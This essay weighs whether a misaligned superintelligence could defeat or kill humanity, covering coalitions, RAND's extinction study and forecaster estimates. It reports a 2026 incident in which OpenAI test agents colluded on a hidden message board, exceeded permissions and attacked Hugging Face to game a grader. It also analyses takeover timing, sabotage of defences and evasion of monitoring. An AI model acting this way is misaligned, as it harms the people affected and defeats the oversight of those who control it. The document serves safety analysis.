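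A superintelligence could survive for a while without new chips. In 2024 Meta reported that training one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Chip problems caused a little under 60% of the interruptions. Even if each of these problems had destroyed a chip, at that rate only about 10% of the chips would have failed in a year, and about 60% would still be working after five. An AI that killed or lost its human workers would therefore need power and basic maintenance almost at once, but might have several years to learn to make chips.

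As automation spreads, people will find it harder to withdraw authority from AI, because fewer of them will know how to do its work. Distrust will probably shrink if AI systems perform well for years, though a few serious betrayals could quickly bring it back. AI's dependence on human labour will shrink more slowly, because replacing that labour requires robots that can do skilled repairs in many places, and most of those robots do not exist yet. Until they do, an AI trying to survive would have a strong reason to keep many people alive and working.

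## Could people and other AI systems combine to stop it?

People have a chance to turn against an AI together while it still needs them to run its power stations and repair its machines. A coalition beat Napoleon, but several coalitions against the Chinese state of Qin fell apart. A coalition against a misaligned superintelligence would also need help from other AI systems, and people might not be able to tell which of those systems were on their side.

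### Defenders would have AI too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that *AI 2027* gives powerful new technology to only one side. In the story's darker ending, an AI infects almost everyone with slow-acting germs in 2030, kills most of them with a chemical trigger and sends drones after the rest. Yet people in the same story should have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

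He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, telling people immediately when they're infected by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, that is a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so with these measures in place measles could barely spread. That figure of 18 assumes the three measures don't overlap, and a designed germ might spread faster than measles. An attacker could also release it in many cities at once and rely less on people infecting one another.

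Buterin doesn't expect people to come through such a war unharmed. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. Deterrence requires much less than a perfect defence, but it would only stop the AI from attacking. If people could never take back the power the AI already had, they would still have been defeated.

His defences depend on three conditions. Countries and cities must have protection that the AI doesn't control, the AI must be unable to hack all of that protection at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He is optimistic about defending against hacking in the long run, because software developers with very good AI could find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. But an attacker who got such AI first would have a large advantage until developers had it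 too.

Buterin wants people to have loyal AI advisers to help them resist persuasion. A person facing a brilliant persuader would then have the help of a slightly less brilliant analyst. He thinks it might be enough at first to give advisers to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

The same may be true of ability in general if, as Grace argues, people with good AI tools can nearly keep up with an AI that acts on its own. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022. If the gap stayed that small, people would lose control more slowly and have more time to respond, for example by subsidising human involvement in important work.

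AI tools with no aims of their own would make good allies, since they couldn't change sides. But Grace accepts that it may be impossible to train a sufficiently capable tool without producing an agent. In that case, a coalition would have to trust systems whose aims might differ from its own.

### Would the other AIs be on our side?

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls a balance of power a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new military technology. But he doesn't think a balance of power helps if AIs as a group have different goals from humans and are willing to work together. The outcome then depends on how the AIs' numbers and resources compare with those of humans. The AI systems that people turned to for protection might be part of the attack.

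Yudkowsky and Soares also expect this, according to Kraus. They argue that people couldn't control the aims of such systems reliably enough to count on their help, so the systems could reach agreements that excluded us. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. That seems right, within limits. An AI that is slightly too eager to please its users is misaligned in a sense, but has no obvious reason to help overthrow them.

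In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks Buterin is wrong to assume that people would have an AI ally. In the story, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading companies have all been racing, so their systems are all misaligned. In the discussion below the post, Abram Demski adds that even hundreds of AI companies would probably train their systems with similar methods and data.

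The number of rival systems matters less than whether they go wrong independently. Suppose there are ten, each with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is about 1 in 1,000. If every company uses the same training method, and it either works or fails for everyone, that chance is 50%.

A loyal AI might also arrive too late. Kokotajlo fears that a loyal AI six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take longer than that. If AI had made research ten times as fast by then, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.

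Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thinks six months would be fine, because factories and other infrastructure take years to build. His point is stronger for weapons that need new industries than for hacking, where a better program can be useful the day it is finished.

Kokotajlo also expects a misaligned AI to sabotage the development of defences. It could visibly fund many projects while neglecting the few that would work. Davidson suggests asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defensive projects and comparing their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that people would struggle to tell an AI with bad intentions from one whose priorities differed slightly from theirs, so too few would agree to act. Davidson's test would probably catch crude sabotage, but people would have to be suspicious enough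 to run it and to act on an ambiguous result.

Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on more than this suggests. Kokotajlo accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and he shares Buterin's worry about treating a single dominant, supposedly aligned AI as the only way to safety. Buterin wants the technology to spread so that nobody gets far ahead, while Kokotajlo wants countries to regulate its development together. Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy, whatever happens with weaker ones. If spreading the technology mostly produced more untrustworthy systems, there would be more AIs that could conspire.

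Karnofsky returned to the subject in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He had by then joined Anthropic. His wife co-founded Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in it. Asked whether takeover would be easy or hard, he guessed that many of the AIs' obstacles would come from coordinating with one another, especially across companies. He thought we would be in great trouble if almost all the AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

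He is more hopeful about a world in which only some AIs turn against us. Having "90% of resources on the side of good" has usually been enough in the past, he says, and responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and fight the rest. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of battle, a force outnumbered nine to one needs fighters 81 times as effective to stay level. But the model assumes that everyone on the larger side is fighting. Qin's rivals were stronger together for a long time, but this helped them little while most of them stayed out of the fighting.

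### Could people split the AIs?

Lukas Finnveden, also replying to Kokotajlo, thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably be able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asks why they would make that deal with one another rather than with people. If just one of them sided with humanity, it could expose all the others. People would then be using Qin's method against the AIs, by making separate deals with them.

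Davidson thinks people would have some advantages as negotiators, because they could make promises through courts and other institutions they have long upheld. An AI that was lying and breaking the law to seize power would have more trouble convincing its partners that it would keep its word. He notes that the winners of revolutions often turn on each other for this reason. Finnveden replies that the AIs wouldn't have to trust one another if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

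People might also fail to offer AIs enough. Finnveden thinks it less than 50% likely that people would promise AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson answers that a small share could satisfy an AI that valued each further gain less than the last.

The main difficulty is enforcement. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argues that a superintelligence would break any deal with us as soon as we were no longer useful, and that we couldn't trust any tools it gave us to check its conduct. This is persuasive for an AI far beyond us that already has its own factories, but less so for one that is about as able as a skilled person and runs on hardware that somebody else can switch off. People who want to make such deals should probably make them early, because later they might not even be able to tell which of two AIs accusing each other was telling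 the truth.

None of this would help much against copies of a single model. They might have no conflicting interests to exploit, and if one copy refused an offer, the others probably would too.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

For a long time, people could only speculate about whether copies of an AI would work together without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of their tasks were impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a way to leave a message where other agents could read it, and asked for help.

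Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

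The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool an automatic grader, not to gain power. They had already found a way to cheat on their tasks, but they thought the grader would check how they had got their answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The way they cooperated is more worrying than what they wanted. One agent became an organiser and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Others pressed agents near the end of their runs to join experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. Many agreed, because the results might help the group. Human coalitions often fail because each member leaves the sacrifices to the others. These agents seem to have had much less of that problem, although nobody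 had told them to work together.

It was also hard for agents to stay out once the attack was under way. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

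Some agents did refuse, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. The agents also coordinated imperfectly, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause. Defenders might even be able to exploit their readiness to take orders from strangers. Qin broke up an alliance with a false rumour, and a false "GO" or "STOP" might do the same to a group of agents that didn't check who had sent it.

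The incident is strong evidence that copies of one model can start working together without any plan to do so. It is weaker evidence about AIs from different companies. According to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a second model accounted for about 5% of the activity, but it was also OpenAI's.

The investigators had too many long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details. OpenAI had run the tests with weaker safeguards than those in its public products. In a later test, adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

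Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that her personal view is that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that people knew of six months earlier. Within another six months, she thinks, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work, while governments came to depend on its systems.

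"Halfway" is hard to interpret here, since nobody has a scale for such things. The July agents were trying to pass a test. They had no factories or army, and they weren't trying to keep permanent control of anything. But a takeover by many copies would require cooperation, and the agents were better at it than Cotra had expected.

### Would people get a warning and act on it?

An AI might attack too early and put everyone on guard. Suppose its chance of success is p if it tries now and q if it waits, and that there is a chance s that it will still be running, with the same aims, when the better opportunity comes. If success is all it cares about, it does better to attack now when

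p > s × q

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning if it attacks now (p) and a 60% chance if it survives to attack later (q). If its chance of surviving until then (s) is 50%, it should wait, because waiting gives it a 30% chance of winning overall. But if its makers will almost certainly replace it first, so that s is only 10%, waiting gives it a 6% chance, and it should attack at once even though it will probably fail.

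Competition between AIs and frequent replacement of old models could therefore produce a series of failed takeover attempts. Each failure would probably lead to more money for safety research, better security and stricter rules, and people might improve their defences faster than AIs improved their attacks. This is one of the better reasons for optimism, but it depends on each AI caring about its own success. An AI that expected its successors to share its aims would lose little by letting its makers replace it. In July, agents near the end of their runs gave up their own chances in order to help others, which suggests that this isn't far-fetched.

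Karnofsky suspects that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing except be as helpful, honest and harmless as possible until it was writing everyone's code and people had learned to trust it with everything. In that case, there might be no bad behaviour to detect. In his earlier essay he guessed that there would be some warning signs, but he doubted that people could always act on them in time, just as the fighting in a revolution can start very quickly despite warning signs.

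Kraus is more optimistic about detection. He suggests using cheap, fast language models to continuously check other AIs' memories, messages and outputs for signs of malice. He also finds it implausible that the world would fail to notice a coming disaster, as it does in the story of Sable, where intelligence agencies blame an AI's cyberattacks on human hackers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asks why, when chatbots began encouraging people's delusions, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of them. Defensive tools aren't always built before they're needed, even when the technology for them might exist.

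The events before the July attack support both sides of this question. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and getting forbidden Internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected system. This erased the board, but those in charge hadn't understood what it was, and the agents soon made another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

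Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had at the time weren't running on these tests. So people could have caught the agents with tools much like those they already had. But the agents made little effort to hide from people, and a system that did hide would be harder to catch.

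OpenAI says that it responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moving staff to work on security and safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

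So OpenAI gave up time and money over an incident that had killed nobody, which is evidence against the view that people would ignore every warning. But the company was deciding for itself when to start again, and it was responding to open misbehaviour. Its response is much weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had only a suspicion about a model that was behaving well and earning it billions.

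Even a short delay might be valuable if people used it well. Karnofsky thinks a few months with AIs of roughly human ability could yield millions of person-years of work on safety. For example, ten million copies working at human speed for four months would do over three million person-years of work. People would still need a way to tell whether the copies were doing that work honestly.

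## Are humans too numerous and scattered to be killed?

If no coalition stopped a misaligned superintelligence, people might still hope that it couldn't reach all of them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026, AI researchers publicly acknowledged some chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. To do that, an AI would have to kill more than eight billion people, including some in deserts, on small islands or deep in forests. The most direct study of whether it could comes from RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy.

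### What RAND found

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. They examined three threats that people often think could end humanity: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

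Vermeer doubts that nuclear weapons could kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. That is about one for every 12,000 square kilometres of land, an area slightly larger than Jamaica. The fallout could not cover all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Although about three-quarters of all species died out after that meteor struck, people can store food and plan ahead, so some would probably live through a nuclear winter.

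The researchers took pandemics more seriously. They thought somebody could probably design an attack that killed nearly everyone it reached, but that some communities would cut themselves off once they understood the danger. In 1918 American Samoa kept influenza out with a strict quarantine and had no deaths from it, while nearby Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. An AI would have to find the isolated communities afterwards and kill them in some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the researchers could neither determine whether such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

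Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, at least near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer says that releasing a smaller mass of these gases than the mass of plastic people make each year could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers call this a "true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

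It would be very hard to hide a chemical industry approaching the size of the plastics industry. Scientists also monitor the air for unexpected gases. In 2018 they reported that somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned gas, a tiny fraction of what this plan would need. Others soon traced much of it to eastern China. However, the emissions had been rising for about five years before they were reported.

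One workable scenario would disprove the hypothesis, but ruling out three would not confirm it, because a method the researchers hadn't considered might still work. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people already know about. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that a better method exists, and one reader complained that the reply gave no concrete example.

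### What an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to kill everyone:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

They think an AI would fail if it lacked any of these. The first requires more than a wish to be in charge, since an AI might want control without wanting anybody dead, and the researchers believe that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. So we would have to assume a more specific, and probably rarer, motive for killing everyone than for defeating humanity in general.

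An AI would also have to wait to attack until it could run without people. If it caused a deadly pandemic before then, it would lose its own electricity. The survivors would have suffered the worst disaster in history, but they would not have been defeated, because they would be rid of the AI and could decide their own future. A separate RAND publication on robotics warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Such an update could quickly give an AI control of many robots, but only ones that already existed.

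An AI that met the last three requirements would almost have won already. It would control the main physical infrastructure, be able to deceive and recruit people, and need nobody's labour, so people would have little left to resist it with. It could probably defeat humanity without killing most of us. Vermeer's conclusion is therefore less reassuring than it first sounds, because he accepts in Scientific American that somebody could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps even unintentionally.

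### How many people would have to die?

Vermeer points out that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The table starts from a population of 8.2 billion.

| Share killed | Survivors | Roughly as many people as |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | the world in 1975 |
| 90% | 820 million | the world in about 1750 |
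| 99% | 82 million | Germany today |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | San Francisco |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | a very small town |

To get from 820,000 survivors to 5,000, an attacker would have to kill more than 99% of the people who had lived through everything so far. They would also be the hardest people to reach. If an attack reaches a share r of the population N, and kills a share k of those it reaches, then

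survivors = N × (1 − r × k)

Even an attack that killed everyone it reached would leave 8.2 million people alive if it missed one person in a thousand.

How the survivors are spread out matters as much as how many there are. If 99.99% of people died at random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none. Five thousand people spread evenly over the world's land would each have an area about the size of Belgium, and most would never meet another person. But 5,000 people who already lived together on an island would still have a working community. The first Polynesian settlers of New Zealand probably numbered only a few hundred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the loss of a population that can reproduce itself, because scattered individuals might live for decades after their species had lost any chance of recovering.

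The RAND researchers accept that an attacker could also combine several methods. If three methods each killed 99.9% of the people still alive, only about eight people would remain. But this assumes that people who survive one method are no more likely than others to survive the next. People on a remote island, for example, might escape all three because they are isolated.

If 820,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would need about 925 years to become 8.2 billion again. The RAND researchers point out that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on possible causes, notes that the Earth has had natural catastrophes that might wipe us out if they happened now. These are so rare that a few centuries of exposure would probably add little risk. An AI that was still running and hostile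 would be a much greater danger to the survivors.

### What forecasters said about survivors

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events, estimated how likely various dangers were and argued about them in teams. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. The table shows the median estimates of the risk from AI by 2100.

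| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought that a catastrophe caused by AI would probably stop well short of extinction. One reason the sceptics often gave was that it would be hard to reach everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of the world. Another said that humanity could survive even the worst biological attack if a single tribe stayed completely isolated. Some also doubted that an AI would bother to hunt such people down, since they would be no more of a threat to it than raccoons are to us.

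The comparison with raccoons is a reasonable argument against expecting deliberate extermination, but humanity could be defeated without being exterminated. Raccoons thrive in many cities and have no say in how people run those cities. If humans survived only because they were too weak to be worth attacking, they would have permanently lost control of their future.

Large numbers don't guarantee survival either. North America had perhaps three to five billion passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. People hunted them for food and cut down the forests where they nested. The pigeons bred in enormous flocks, which made them easy to find, whereas people can hide and live in many more places. But the pigeons' extinction shows that a more powerful species can wipe out billions of animals without meaning to.

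Participants in the tournament that Scott Alexander discusses in *The Extinction Tournament* rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction. He suggests that this may be because an AI, unlike a disease, can deliberately hunt down survivors. One company's satellites already photograph nearly all of the world's land every day, in enough detail to show buildings and fields but not people. A small group might stay hidden from an AI with similar images, but probably not if it began to farm and build on a large scale. Survivors might therefore have to remain weak to avoid being found and killed.

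The tournament's forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, had probably cost more. Several participants later complained that others had made little effort. However, doubts about AI progress only partly explain the superforecasters' doubts about extinction. When those who replied to a later survey were asked to suppose that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and for extinction by 2200 it was 3%.

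The institute followed this up in 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The estimates differed partly because the groups disagreed about whether killing every human would remain difficult for a very advanced AI. Their estimates were much closer for the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

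Neither project included a direct question about defeat. In the 2023 project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left the population or the economy tiny for a million years. An AI that ruled billions of people forever would not have counted. In a more relevant survey from February 2026, 59 people at a conference on existential risk gave a median chance of 25% that humans would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. But most of them had chosen to work on these dangers, so we would expect their estimates to be high.

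### Does control come first?

The Existential Risk Observatory's main reply to RAND is that an AI would not have to kill everyone to win. Conquerors usually stop once they have destroyed their opponents' ability or will to resist. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

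The bombing of Rotterdam is weak evidence that a certain death rate will make a country surrender. It came on the fifth day of an invasion that the Dutch army was already losing, and the Germans threatened to destroy more cities. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians to bombing over the following year and did not surrender, so no fixed death rate makes a country give up. The Dutch surrender wasn't permanent either. The Dutch government carried on the war from London, and Allied armies drove the Germans out by 1945. If an AI ruled everywhere, there would be no free government in exile or Allied army to reverse a surrender.

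Still, a society can lose control of its future without being wiped out. Mexico, Peru and many others did while millions of their people were still alive. The RAND researchers examined only whether three methods could cause extinction, and an AI could fail to cause extinction with any of them and still rule the survivors.

One reader accused the Observatory of unfairly changing its argument, since losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping people out. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can make some of its members kill the others, or give them a false reason to build weapons. It pointed out that past genocides had needed little technology. In Rwanda in 1994, for example, perpetrators killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, largely with machetes and small arms.

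But those killers expected to be alive afterwards. People would be much less willing to help exterminate everyone, including themselves, so an AI would have to deceive them to the end or use machines to finish the killing. It would also have to control places that no government really controls today. Unlimited time would make both problems much easier. An AI that could prevent all births would only have to wait about 120 years for everyone to die. "Easy" seems too strong for an AI that has just seized power, but it may be about right for one that nobody has been able to challenge for a century.

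Readers of the writer Richard Hanania argued that killing people is easier than ruling them. Hanania had written that intelligence brings diminishing returns. He had imagined an AI working its way up through ordinary politics, where even a brilliant mind struggles to predict how people and states will interact. His readers replied that a president who orders a nuclear strike can kill millions without understanding anything about their lives. Hanania agreed that he had been looking at the problem the wrong way.

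Hanania's readers were right that destroying humanity requires less foresight than governing it. But an attacker trying to kill everyone would have to predict how people would flee, hide and isolate themselves, and could get no further help from those it had already killed. An AI would also have to develop the attack, and Hanania thinks this would require something like research institutions, not just fast thinking.

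An AI could also rule people without governing them well. If it no longer needed human workers, it would only have to keep people from threatening it. Killing a billion people may well be easier than governing them, but the last few thousand would probably be easier to keep powerless than to find and kill. Some of Hanania's readers suggested that the AI could threaten to kill everyone. If people obeyed permanently, humanity would be defeated without going extinct.

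### Could we die out as a side effect?

An AI that had taken control might cause human extinction without trying to. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, a website run by volunteers and specialists, accepts that a nuclear or biological attack would probably leave survivors in remote places. But it predicts that a superintelligence with uncontested control would expand its industry much faster than people ever have. The AI might cover the land with power stations and factories, warm the planet with their waste heat, or eventually take the Earth apart for materials, and living somewhere remote would protect nobody from these changes.

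A rough calculation shows how quickly waste heat could become a problem. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If x is the waste heat as a share of that sunlight, a simple model of how planets radiate heat gives

warming ≈ 255 × ((1 + x)^¼ − 1) °C

If an industry doubled its energy use every year, then after a little over nine years it would be using a tenth as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight, which would warm the planet by about 6°C. In under 13 years it would be using as much as Earth absorbs, and the warming would be nearly 50°C. If its energy use grew by only 2% a year, reaching that level would take about 440 years.

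Real warming could differ a lot, because the model leaves out effects such as melting ice and changing clouds. The extra energy would have to come from somewhere other than the sunlight that already warms the ground, such as nuclear fusion or solar power collected in space. No large economy has ever doubled in a year, and China's took about seven years at its fastest. The calculation shows that an expanding industry could reach people whom no weapon had reached, not that an AI would do this.

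*But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason why an AI might not leave us alone. An AI could burn living things for energy, and an early boost might let it reach more distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. As I recall, the essay estimates that burning everything alive on a square metre would yield about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there, so the AI could get the same energy by collecting sunlight for about ten days. Destroying all life to save that time would be worthwhile only if the AI cared very little about living things or very much about speed.

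Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident at OpenAI, uses similar reasoning to argue that extinction is less likely than many people suppose. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he accepts that industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and require the AIs to give up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough for the AIs to spare them. The AIs might have picked up such a wish in training, or they might expect some other civilisation to reward them for sparing people.

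He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive of this kind, and about 20% likely that a slight motive would not be enough, because they might be impatient, racing against other AIs, or never act on something they cared about so little. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. One reader put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the result to 12%. Nobody has good evidence for either number, since both depend on what a mind that doesn't yet exist would want.

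Greenblatt also allows for deaths during the takeover. He expects weaker AIs to kill more people than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing people. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

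Some survivors in his other 75% might not be living freely. He mentions that AIs with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, so humans would lose control in every one of these outcomes, even if nobody died.
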